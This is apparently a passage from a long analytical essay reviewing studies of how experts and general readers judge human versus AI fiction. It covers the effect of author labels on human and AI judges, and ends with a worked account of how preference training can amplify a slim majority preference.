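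These readers were much less hostile to prompted AI than the MFA writers were. Perhaps their expertise was too mixed to produce a shared preference. The human endings may also have been easier to match, since some of the writers were amateurs, and 14 of the 25 stories were entertainment fiction or light novels, a Japanese form of young adult fiction. Or each human opening may have given ChatGPT-4 a style to continue, as fine-tuning gave GPT-4o a style to copy. We can't tell which of these mattered, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest preference for human endings.

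### Do newer models still have a recognisable style?

The participants in both experiments judged prose by models from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. But AI prose evidently still has recognizable habits. For *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, and asked other models to identify the source of each. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

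This makes it less likely that companies have already removed whatever the MFA writers objected to. But human experts might not notice or dislike the habits a model detects, because a model could identify a text from word patterns that no reader cares about.

In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, reported in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared 45 pairs of scripts based on novels. They also preferred human scripts to AI ones, whether or not the model had a library of writing skills drawn from 20 other novels. The human scripts won by less when the model had the library, an improvement like the one from fine-tuning, but smaller. Five readers and 15 pairs per comparison are too few to conclude much about readers in general.

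### Thirty pages instead of one

In a larger test of 2026 models, readers spent hours reading the prose. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, used openings of about 8,000 English words each from 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Professional translators produced the published versions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 drafted, reviewed and revised the AI versions in several rounds.

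The researchers recruited 15 keen readers, who said they read between 12 and 120 books a year, and assigned two of them to each novel. Each reader read both versions in full without knowing which was which, and said which one they would rather continue reading. At least a day later, they compared the versions again in sections of about 300 words.

Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons of the full excerpts (63%, confidence interval 44% to 80%), which was not statistically significant. They also preferred it in 522 of 772 comparisons of short sections (68%), which was significant. The preference was about equally strong in both tasks, but the second produced many more judgments.

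Readers' preferences also depended heavily on the novel. They preferred the AI translation in anywhere from 4% of one book's sections to 88% of another's. The AI translations were more uneven within each book, too. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the AI sections and 12% of the human ones. A test that uses one short passage per book could easily miss this unevenness, or happen to use an unusually good or bad page.

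The two readers of each novel preferred the same full version for only six of the 15 books, which is no better than chance. They agreed on 64% of the short sections, and on 80% of the sections where both thought one version was much better. Personal taste seems to have mattered more when they judged thirty pages than when they judged a single page.

Readers correctly identified the AI version in just 17 of 30 comparisons, so they weren't simply voting against text they recognised as AI. But in 28 of 30, they believed the version they preferred was the human one. Their guesses may have influenced their preferences, or they may have assumed that the better translation must be human.

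These were keen readers rather than an expert panel, yet they preferred the human work, while the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment preferred AI. One likely reason is that the human work was stronger here. Professional translators had prepared their versions for publication, while the MFA writers were producing short imitations for $75 each. The AI's task was also harder, because a translator has to deal with a difficult sentence, while someone writing an imitation can choose an easier scene.

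Readers of the translations often chose the human version because it was smoother and easier to follow. General readers in the imitation experiment liked the same qualities in the AI writing, so both groups may have been choosing the more readable text, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

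## How much does a known author change the verdict?

The readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment did not know who had written the passages they compared. Critics, prize judges and book buyers usually do know, so two groups with the same taste in prose may disagree about a book because they know different things about it.

In the 1970s Chuck Ross, a freelance writer in Los Angeles, tested whether publishers would accept a successful novel without its author's name. He retyped *Steps* by Jerzy Kosinski and submitted it as the work of an unknown writer named Erik Demos. The novel had won the National Book Award in 1969, and Museum of Hoaxes' *Hoaxes Throughout History* reports that it had sold over 400,000 copies by 1975. That year Ross sent 21 pages to four publishers, who all rejected them. Kosinski advised him to offer the whole book next time, and two years later he did. In all,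 14 publishers and 13 literary agents failed to recognise the novel, and none accepted it. Random House, its original publisher, sent a form letter. Ross published his account in the magazine New West, and Time's *Polish Joke* summarised it.

Ross wanted to show that an unknown writer can hardly ever get published by posting a novel to publishers, and his results support that. They are much weaker evidence that editors can't recognise good prose, because some recipients never read the book. One agent had no time for unsolicited fiction, and another had no record of receiving the book. Ross later sent a lightly disguised script of the film *Casablanca* to 217 agencies, and most returned it unread.

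Several people who did read *Steps* liked the writing. Readers at Houghton Mifflin expressed "admiration for writing and style" and compared the author to Kosinski, but thought the book did not form a satisfactory whole. Harcourt Brace Jovanovich called the prose lucid but was not excited by the content. An agent found the book too fragmented and dreamlike to sell. The compliments may have been politeness, but none of these readers objected to the prose.

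The number of rejections is also less impressive than it looks. A 5% chance of acceptance would be very good for an unsolicited manuscript. If each of the 27 publishers and agents had that chance of accepting the book, and they decided independently, all of them would refuse it about a quarter of the time.

Ross also had no comparison group. To measure the effect of Kosinski's name, he would have needed to send the same unfamiliar manuscript to some editors under that name and to others without it. The editors might have rejected *Steps* even with his name on it, and the prize jury may have been unusual in admiring the book. The Modern Novel's *Jerzy Kosinski* expresses sympathy for the publishers and suggests that the award may have been partly compensation for an earlier novel that had not won. The novelist David Foster Wallace, however, considered *Steps* underappreciated.

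### The same passages with different labels

Researchers can measure the effect of an author's name by changing the name and keeping the text the same. *A rose by any other name* (Bar-Hillel, Maharshak and colleagues, 2012) found that a poet's reputation improves readers' evaluations of a poem. *Poets and Poetry* (Bar-Hillel, 2011), an earlier summary of the research, reported that readers without literary training could hardly tell how good the poems were. A famous name may matter most to readers who are unsure how to judge the text.

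In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) ran a similar test with human and AI prose. They took 30 passages from Barbara Wright's English translation of *Exercises in Style*, Raymond Queneau's 1947 French book that retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The 30 included a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney dialect. GPT-4 then rewrote Queneau's plainest version in each of the 30 styles, following a one-line instruction.

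From each of five pairs of passages, 556 people chose the passage that better matched the intended style. One group saw no information about authorship, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

| Labels on the passages | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI models' choices of GPT-4's version |
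|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

GPT-4's share of people's choices was 13.7 percentage points higher when the labels were swapped than when they were correct (95% confidence interval roughly 9 to 18), so at least about one choice in seven depended on the label. Averaged over the two labelled groups, people chose the passage labelled as human 57% of the time and the passage GPT-4 actually wrote 55% of the time. The label mattered at least as much as the difference between the texts, partly because people found the texts about equally good matches for the style. A label would probably change fewer choices if one passage were plainly better.

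People also decided faster when they had labels, in about 90 seconds instead of 116. They may have read less carefully because the label gave them an easy reason to choose.

One label named Queneau and his translator and the other named GPT-4, so people may have been responding partly to a famous writer's name. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on AI models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and with a label that described the AI as award-winning. The models' bias stayed about the same size, but they didn't test people with these labels, so we don't know how much of people's 13.7-point bias came from Queneau's reputation. Also, the question was about matching a style, and people might answer differently if asked which passage was better written.

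One of the styles was a lipogram, in which the writer must avoid a chosen letter. Wright's translation contains no "e", while GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. People chose GPT-4's lipogram in 12 of 31 cases when the labels were correct and in 6 of 33 when they were swapped, so labeling it as human did not help it. The samples are too small to show that the label hurt it, but the result fits the idea that labels matter less when readers can check the text against a clear rule.

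### Why AI judges need blind tests too

Swapping the author labels changed the AI models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, two and a half times as much as it changed people's. All 13 models showed the bias. On the lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, the models chose GPT-4's faulty version in 11 of 38 cases when the labels were correct and in 23 of 36 when they were swapped.

In a second experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with versions that each of the same models had written. Swapping the labels reversed 32.5% of the choices and raised the share of choices for the AI passages by 25.8 points. These figures imply that about 29% of choices moved towards the passage labelled as human and 3% moved away from it. If the models had simply been inconsistent, the changes would have gone equally in both directions.

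The models' explanations changed along with their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction passage when the labels were correct, but called the same words excessive when the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels reversed which passage an argument supported about 30% of the time when the argument was about whether a passage followed the rules of its style, but only 9% of the time when it was about clarity. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not show what caused the choices.

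Haverals and Martin suggest that preference-based training taught the models to defer to human judgment, but they did not test this. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less biased. Researchers who use a model to score prose can avoid the problem by hiding the author's identity from it.

### Whole stories by people and ChatGPT

For *Bot or not* (Judgment and Decision Making, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked readers to rate complete short stories. According to *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told some readers that a person had written their story and others that AI had, whether or not this was true.

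Readers rated AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026). But they also rated a story higher when they believed a person had written it, whoever the real author was. The highest ratings therefore went to AI stories falsely labeled as human-written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

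The effect of the label is the more secure of these two findings, because different readers rated the same stories. The advantage for AI rests on only three stories from each side, so one unusually dull human story could skew the result, and adding more readers would not correct that.

Other experiments found a label effect in the same direction. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated poems and stories lower when they believed AI had written them. The bias persisted when researchers tried to reduce it, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Porter and Machery also found that labels changed readers' ratings of poems.

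### Do readers enjoy the text less, or only rate it lower?

A reader who learns that AI wrote a story might enjoy it less, or might enjoy it just as much but give it a lower score on principle. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found some evidence of lower enjoyment. In an experiment with 325 readers, those who believed AI had written a piece of contemporary fiction reported feeling less absorbed in it. A second experiment with 489 readers found the same effect, although it was smaller for science fiction. But readers rated their own absorption, so those who disapproved of AI could have lowered that rating too.

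In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) also measured what readers did. GPT-4 wrote a story in the style of the fiction author Jason Brown, according to the researchers' article on WordDisk. The researchers told half of their 654 participants that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. After reading the first half of the story, participants rated it and said how much money or work they would give up to read the rest.

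Readers who believed AI had written the story rated it significantly lower, but they spent about as long reading it and were willing to give up about as much to finish it. This suggests that the label changed people's stated opinions more than their interest in the story. But with about 327 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small difference in interest.

A reader may have a good reason to rate a story lower on learning that an AI wrote it. If they value fiction as communication from another person, it matters to them that no person meant what the story says. But that is a preference about authorship, and we shouldn't count it as a judgment of the prose.

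### Are experts harder to sway?

There is very little evidence on this. None of these experiments gave an expert panel and a crowd the same passages with the same randomly assigned labels, so we can't say whether the labels influence experts or crowds more.

*Bot or not* comes closest, but it tested whether people could identify AI stories, which is a different skill from ignoring a label. In two further experiments, 905 participants read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Self-described fiction experts did no better than the rest, but self-described AI experts did. In *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, the novelist Dan Holloway concludes that people immersed in creative work generally can't tell AI stories from human ones. That goes too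 far, because the participants were online volunteers who rated their own expertise, and many may have had no professional experience of writing or editing.

Experts may rely less on labels than general readers do, because they notice more in a text and agree more about its quality. The members of Chakrabarty and colleagues' MFA panel, for example, agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. But experts may also rely more on labels, because they recognise more names and know more about authors' reputations. Claire Squires thought that acclaimed authors got onto the Saltire longlist almost automatically, although some may have earned their places by writing better books.

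Experts may also feel more strongly about AI. In the Villanova study, people with a favourable view of AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as AI-written than sceptics did. Writers who see AI as a threat to their work might therefore mark down stories with that label more than general readers would, even if the writers are better at judging prose.

Testing whether author labels affect experts and general readers differently would take a lot of experts' time. Suppose swapping the labels changes general readers' choices by 14 percentage points and experts' choices by 7. Researchers would need about 3,200 labelled comparisons from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if every judgment were independent. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 1,440 judgments from their expert panel.

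### What a comparison has to hide

Labels can make groups with the same taste appear to differ. Haverals and Martin assigned people to groups at random, yet those who judged blind leaned towards GPT-4 and those who saw correct labels did not. If the first group had been students and the second editors, a researcher might have concluded that students like AI prose more than editors do.

Knowing the author can't explain the main disagreement in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, because both groups judged blind. The 43-point gap between experts and general readers over GPT-4o's prose was also three times as large as the effect of swapping the labels on Queneau's exercises. After fine-tuning, the gap was only 12 points, so labels could have hidden or doubled it if only one group had seen them.

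To show that two groups disagree about prose, researchers need to compare their judgments when neither group knows the author. Random labels can also work, as in the Villanova study, if each text carries each label equally often, because researchers can then average over the labels to compare the texts.

Readers can still guess a text's source when the name is removed, as they did in Ferstler and colleagues' test of literary translations, and the guess may influence their choice. Researchers can reduce this risk by not mentioning AI until readers have chosen, as Haverals and Martin did with their blind group. Researchers also need to avoid passages that readers may recognise.

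Researchers who study sales, prizes or Goodreads ratings can't hide the author from the people judging the work, but they can try to remove outside influences statistically. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher and colleagues checked whether the features that predicted people's preferences reflected something outside the text, such as the time of day a story was posted. Such checks can correct only for influences that researchers have thought of and can measure, and an author's reputation is harder to measure than the time of a post.

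## What does each group reward in a text?

Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked their judges to explain each choice between a human and an AI passage in two to five sentences, quoting from the passages. General readers most often praised writing that "flows well", is well organised or easy to follow. When a passage moved them, they called it powerful or beautiful but rarely said what produced the effect. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, compared with 79) and quoted more. They discussed the narrator's point of view, how much the passage revealed about a character's inner life, and what its images contributed. They criticised repetition, overwriting and voices that seemed affected.

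Experts also disliked writing that explained too much. Two of them rejected the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for this reason. In the scene, a narrator from a working-class family eats in a restaurant and watches a richer girl with her father. The rejected passage explains that the narrator's class was "written all over my face". In the other passage, the narrator sees the girl eating yogurt and says, "I didn't know what yogurt was." One expert found the explanation condescending, and the other liked the yogurt passage because it "keeps us guessing".

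Judges can notice the same quality in a passage and still disagree about its value. Given two passages about art and New York, an expert chose the more abstract one, calling it "more sophisticated and interesting". A general reader agreed that it was "effective in describing complex thoughts and ideas" but preferred the other, which was "easier to follow".

These explanations are only a rough guide to why people chose as they did. The researchers picked the published examples to illustrate the pattern. All the experts had taught undergraduate writing classes, so they had practice at explaining what is wrong with a page. General readers may have reacted to the same faults without being able to name them. The experts' reasons also differed. Two quoted the same image of a blue pot from an imitation of Cheryl Strayed, but one admired how specific it was and the other how it projected the narrator's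 feelings onto an object. After learning which passages came from AI, one expert admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability", the standard that general readers had used openly.

### Working backwards from people's choices

Another approach is to ignore what readers say and work out their priorities from what they choose. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, did this for 101 readers and 1,471 short texts from five earlier experiments with human and AI writing. They assumed that a reader gives each feature of a text a weight and prefers the text with the higher total:

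score = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

Two readers can agree completely about what the texts are like and still prefer different ones. In an invented example, Reader A gives ease of reading a weight of 0.7 and variety of themes a weight of 0.3, while Reader B swaps the two weights.

| | Ease of reading | Variety of themes | Reader A's score | Reader B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
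| Story P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Story Q | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

To estimate how much weight real readers give to different features of a text, Marco and colleagues first measured 17 features of every text. These included sentence length, reading difficulty, positivity of tone, how evenly the text was divided among themes, and how easily a language model could predict the words. For each reader, they then took every pair of texts the reader had scored differently, calculated how the two differed on each feature, and trained a model to predict the preferred text from these differences. The models also accounted for interactions between features, and they predicted better than models that just added up the features. Finally, the researchers recorded how heavily each model relied on each feature and used software to group readers with similar priorities into two clusters, without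 giving it any information about who was an expert.

| Readers | Number | What they judged | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | 68 | Film synopses of about 80 words | Mostly the first |
| Workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks | 10 | Short stories | Mostly the first |
| Creative writing students | 10 | Comic stories, all from one prompt | Split between the two |
| Editors, scholars and writing instructors | 6 | Film synopses of about 600 words | Mostly the second |
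| Experts from *Art or Artifice?* | 7 | Stories from *The New Yorker* and AI versions | Mostly the second |

Most of the 78 lay readers fell into one cluster and most of the 13 experts into the other. In the mostly lay cluster, the most important features were sentence length, how deeply clauses were nested, vocabulary and reading difficulty. In the mostly expert cluster, they were variety of themes, variation in sentence length, variety of rhetorical devices, and tone.

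A weight shows that a feature helps to predict a reader's choices, but not whether the reader likes more or less of it. To find the direction, Marco and colleagues looked at the texts each group favoured. The business students slightly preferred the AI synopses, which used fewer long words but had longer sentences, averaging 28 words against 25 in the human ones. The experts favoured human texts that were less cheerful and moved less predictably from one sentence to the next. Marco and colleagues also say that the business students' preferred synopses had a more varied vocabulary, but this finding is doubtful because their measure of variety averaged −239 for the AI synopses and −646 for the human ones, and by their own formula it can't be negative.

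The bigger problem is that experts and lay readers judged different texts. The six editors, scholars and instructors compared synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron with GPT-4's, and preferred GPT-4's in only 13% of comparisons. GPT-4's synopses were much more cheerful, with an average tone of 0.78 compared with Pron's 0.05. A model could predict most of these experts' choices from tone alone, even if the experts were responding to Pron's sentences and not to tone. The business students read synopses by a small language model and ordinary human writers, which were much more alike, so other features would help predict their choices. Some of the students also saw author labels on the synopses.

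The two clusters may therefore reflect differences in the texts as well as in the readers. Researchers could check this by fitting the same models to comparisons that both groups judged, such as those of Chakrabarty and Dhillon.

### Do experts reward unusual language?

A phrase can be original because nobody else would think of it or because it makes no sense. To separate these possibilities, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers whether expressions from *New Yorker* fiction and from AI passages with similar content made sense on their own, worked in context and were novel. The researchers counted an expression as creative if it passed all three tests. They also calculated how rare each sequence of words was in the trillions of words used to train the AI models.

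The writers were more likely to judge an expression creative if it was rare, but they judged only about 9% of the rarest quarter creative. One writer admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", although its sequence of words was fairly common. GPT-5's description of someone praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was much rarer, but was judged not to work in context.

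The writers' high agreement scores, a kappa of 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for whether an expression worked in context, are weak evidence that experts find the same phrases original. This version of kappa is calculated as if judges who guess would say yes half the time, but the writers marked only about 7% of expressions as novel. Two judges who each marked 7% at random would agree on 87% of expressions, nearly always because neither had marked them, and would get a kappa of 0.74.

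Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether these qualities affect which passage people prefer. They used two existing collections of 450 comparisons each. In one, expert writers chose between imitations of famous authors by MFA writers and by AI. In the other, users of LMArena, a website for comparing language models, chose between texts by two models. GPT-5 counted the novel expressions in each passage and the expressions that didn't work in context. The table shows how the odds of choosing a passage changed when it had more of either kind than its rival. These changes are most likely for a difference of one standard deviation.

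| The passage had more | Experts | LMArena users |
|---|---|---|
| Novel expressions | × 1.88 (p = 0.014) | × 1.24 (p = 0.054) |
| Expressions that didn't work in context | × 0.95 (p = 0.83) | × 0.77 (p = 0.020) |

For a passage that would otherwise have an even chance, extra novelty raises that chance to 65% with experts and 55% with the crowd. Extra expressions that don't work in context lower it to 44% with the crowd and hardly affect it with experts.

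The best-supported finding is that experts prefer passages with more novel expressions. The evidence isn't strong enough to conclude that the crowd cares less about novelty, or that it minds expressions that don't work more than experts do. Based on the published standard errors and p-values, the difference between the two groups has a p-value of about 0.14 for novel expressions and 0.42 for ones that don't work, so neither is statistically significant. The groups also judged different texts. And GPT-5 was poor at finding the expressions that writers thought didn't work, scoring 13.5 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 41 for novel ones, so the experts may well have disliked some that it missed.

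### Seven readers with different priorities

Readers with similar backgrounds can also reward different things. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments compared 60 pairs of short stories, all written by AI. The researchers chose the students from 70 applicants, partly for their experience of reviewing stories. For each pair, the students chose which story rated higher on each of five qualities (authenticity, engagement, empathy, emotional impact and narrative complexity) and picked an overall favourite.

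Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, averaged 0.07, which is close to chance. Two readers picked the same overall favourite only 52% of the time. For one pair of stories, one reader preferred the first for being "straightforward in depicting the stages of life", while another preferred the second because it "delves deeper" into a character.

The researchers argue that the readers had different standards and weren't choosing at random. They estimated how well each reader's answers on the five criteria predicted that reader's overall favourite. Two readers relied mainly on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave weight to nearly all the criteria. For six of the seven readers, at least one criterion matched the overall choice well, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83.

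This could also happen if readers picked a favourite first and then gave it credit for everything else. All seven readers agreed on three pairs, which the researchers take as a sign that readers can agree when one story is clearly better. But seven people tossing coins would all agree on one pair in 64, or about one pair in this experiment, and would agree on three or more about 7% of the time. An earlier version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) is more cautious and lists random noise and fatigue among the possible causes. Asking the same people to judge some pairs again a month later would help distinguish settled tastes from noise, because only settled tastes should produce the same choices.

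The choice of stories probably also lowered agreement. When Harel-Canada and colleagues introduced these criteria in 2024, their readers rated stories by people and by much weaker models, and the average of five readers' ratings had a reliability of 0.60. For five readers in the new experiment, the figure would be about 0.27. When two stories are about equally good, small differences in priorities can decide which one each reader prefers.

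### Careful readers of anonymous poems

Readers can disagree with established critics even when they have plenty of time. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards describes giving audiences at Cambridge and elsewhere four printed poems at a time, without the poets' names, and asking for written comments a week later. Most of the readers were undergraduates studying English. About 60% handed in comments, and most of those had read every poem at least four separate times.

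The students preferred minor magazine poets to John Donne, Gerard Manley Hopkins and Christina Rossetti. Bredin, in *I. A. Richards and the Philosophy of Practical Criticism*, quotes an account that called this result "horrifying". Richards traced many of the students' judgments to a few recurring problems. Some readers could not work out what a poem meant. Some judged a poem by their "stock responses", or ready-made reactions to a subject such as death or religion. Others had "technical presuppositions", such as the belief that certain words are too ugly for poetry.

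Two studies in 1977 repeated all or part of the experiment. According to *I. A. Richards, 1893–1979*, readers now favoured somewhat different poems, but they still misunderstood what they read, relied on stock responses and used criticism to justify their first emotional reactions. This is another reason to be cautious about the explanations that Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected. A reader who says that a passage flows well may have liked it for something else.

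Richards did not compare his students with experts. He expected members of a learned literary society to agree more, "or at least in their style", but thought they might still surprise people. His experiment also influenced how later experts learned to read. The University of Cambridge's *Introduction to Practical Criticism* says he wanted students to concentrate on "the words on the page", and Bredin calls the resulting exercise essential to literary studies in much of the English-speaking world. Modern experts who quote a line and explain its effect are partly following their training.

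### What changes on a second reading?

Dixon, Bortolussi and colleagues (1993), in *Literary processing and interpretation*, proposed separating the features of a text from its effects on a particular population of readers. For example, a 90-word sentence is a feature, and whether it confuses or delights people is an effect that may differ between students and critics. One general reader in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", but an admirer of Wallace might have chosen the passage because of them.

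In later experiments, people appreciated literary stories more on a second reading, but not when researchers had removed the stories' literary features. Ordinary readers might therefore enjoy difficult prose more than their response to a single quick reading suggests. This may partly explain why Booker judges, who reread the shortlist, disagree with the public.

Bortolussi and Dixon later argued that people react to their own mental picture of a story and not directly to its text, as OnFiction's *the mind and text* (2015) reports. In one of their experiments, readers' engagement was unrelated to how accurately they remembered the sentences they had just read. If a general reader loses track of who is speaking in a passage and an expert does not, they are in a sense judging different stories.

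### Ease, exposure or training?

General readers may differ from experts because difficult prose takes them more effort, so they choose what is easier to read. This fits the reasons they gave, and also the crowd's preference for beginners' poems over those from *Poetry* magazine. The seven undergraduates also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences. Across the 60 pairs, the difference in sentence length correlated at −0.59 with how many readers chose a story. This correlation is probably too strong, because the seven readers agreed so little that their average has a reliability of about 0.22, which would normally limit its correlation with anything else to about 0.47.

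Ease of reading can't be the whole explanation, though. The business students preferred synopses with longer sentences. And after Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on literary novels, general readers chose its passages more often, even though they also found the passages much closer in style to authors such as Han Kang. If ease decided their choices, they should have chosen the AI's passages less often, unless fine-tuning also made its prose easier to read.

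A different explanation is that experts have read more. Someone who reads hundreds of stories a year has seen "My heart raced" many times, but the phrase may still work on an occasional reader. Experts who teach have also seen the same faults in student work. The experts complained of platitudes, but clichés explained only about 16% of the link between AI-detector scores and their choices. Research on films fits this explanation, because ratings by IMDb users, many of them enthusiasts, were much closer to critics' ratings than students' ratings were. Exposure to AI writing may matter separately. Saakyan and colleagues cite Russell and colleagues (2025), who found that people who use AI to write are better at recognising AI text, partly by its typical vocabulary.

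The third explanation is that experts have learned a particular taste. One MFA writer told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that students in these programmes "have the same canon", and another compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" with the effect of the programmes. The two experts who objected to over-explanation in the Ernaux passage were applying the workshop rule "show, don't tell". A panel trained elsewhere might have valued the clearer passage.

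Some evidence counts against this. The six experts who preferred Pron's synopses to GPT-4's were editors, scholars and instructors who worked with Spanish texts, so a preference for literary human prose over AI prose isn't limited to American MFA graduates. The gifted high-school writers in the study by Kaufman, Gentile and Baer agreed closely with experts years before they could have taken an MFA. And *What is literariness?* argues that literary response comes from a distinctive way of reading, not simply from learned conventions. But literary education in different countries may teach similar tastes, and the high-school writers had already chosen a writing programme.

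All three explanations could be partly right, and most existing studies can't separate them because experts read difficult prose more easily than general readers, have read more of it, and have had training. The table shows the results researchers could expect from better experiments if only one explanation were true.

| Experiment | Ease | Exposure | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General readers judge passages again after rereading them | They move towards the experts | Little change | Little change |
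| General readers first read a hundred AI passages | Little change | They tire of the clichés and move towards the experts | Little change |
| Experienced editors of thrillers and romances judge the passages | They agree with MFA writers | They agree with MFA writers | They often disagree with MFA writers |

The experiment with AI passages would need a second group that read a hundred human passages instead. Without that group, we couldn't tell whether general readers changed their minds because of the AI passages or because they had practised judging prose.

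Researchers could also test MFA students at the start and end of their degrees. But the students would read a great deal in between, so a change in their taste could come from the reading or from the teaching. People who apply to these programmes may also already like difficult prose. A fair comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed a place and kept reading just as much.

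## What does preference training do with the disagreement?

When general readers choose plainer prose, their choices can become training data for a language model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, divide preference-based training into three steps: collecting choices between pairs of texts, fitting a reward model to those choices, and training the language model to get high rewards without changing too much from its starting point.

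### From choices to rewards

Each choice goes into the data as a pair of texts and a winner. In *LitBench*, for example, Fein, Russo and colleagues trained reward models for creative writing on 43,827 pairs of stories they collected from Reddit. Developers usually combine everyone's choices and leave out who made each one when they train the reward model, so the model can't distinguish a novelist's vote from a business student's.

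Most reward models turn these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry equation, which dates from 1952:

P = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

P is the chance that a rater prefers text A to text B, r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two texts, and e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the rewards matters, since adding 5 to both would leave P unchanged. Turning the equation round gives that difference:

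r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The difference is 0 if raters split evenly, 0.28 if 57% prefer A, and 2.2 if 90% do. The developer trains the reward model so that the chances it predicts fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The equation treats quality as a single scale that everybody reads with some random error, so disagreement between groups looks the same as indecision. If 57 people out of 100 choose A over B, the difference in quality comes out as 0.28 whether all 100 were unsure or 57 firmly preferred A and 43 firmly preferred B.

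### How many experts would it take?

Suppose that A is a passage in the usual style of a prompted language model and B is a trained writer's version of the same scene. Experts choose A 27% of the time and general readers 57%. These are the rounded averages from the blind comparison by Chakrabarty and colleagues, but applying them to a single pair of texts is only an illustration. If experts cast a share w of the votes, the pooled share for A is:

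0.27w + 0.57(1 − w) = 0.57 − 0.30w

This stays above 50% unless w is at least 0.07 / 0.30, or 23%. The experts can win with fewer than half the votes because they are more united. Their choices are 23 points from an even split, while the general readers' choices are only 7 points from one.

With the unrounded averages, 27.3% and 57.4%, experts would need 25% of the votes to outweigh general readers. Across the three models in the experiment, that threshold ranges from 1% for Gemini's prose, about which general readers had no preference, to 28% for GPT-4o's and 59% for Claude's, which the experts disliked much less. The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to any particular model. Experts cast 450 of the experiment's 3,300 votes on quality, or 14%. A developer who pooled all the votes would find that 53% favoured the AI passages.

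### How 57% becomes 94%

A reward model is most reliable for texts like those that people have judged. Without some restraint, a language model could drift towards strange texts that happen to score well. The third step therefore looks for the balance that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL

The average is over the texts that the trained model writes, and β is the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model, and is 0 if nothing has changed. It is the sum over all texts y of π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), where π(y) is the chance that the trained model writes y and π₀(y) is the chance that the starting model does.

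*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one text to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) must be the same for every text. Solving for π(y) gives:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular shortcut that trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model but is designed to reach the same optimum.

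For two texts, dividing the formula for A by the formula for B gives a simpler result:

trained odds of A = starting odds of A × (P / (1 − P))^(1/β)

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If the starting model was equally likely to write A or B and only general readers vote, a β of 0.1 gives trained odds of (0.57 / 0.43)^10, or about 17 to 1. Using the unrounded 57.4% raises the difference in reward from 0.28 to 0.30 and the odds to about 20 to 1. At a β of 0.01, the odds for a 57% preference would exceed a trillion to one.

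The next table shows why the optimum is so lopsided. It compares four models that write A at different rates, with B's reward set at 0 and A's at 0.282.

| How often the model writes A | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.141 | 0 | 0.141 |
| 57% (in proportion to the votes) | 0.161 | 0.001 | 0.160 |
| 94% (the optimum) | 0.266 | 0.048 | 0.218 |
| 100% | 0.282 | 0.069 | 0.213 |

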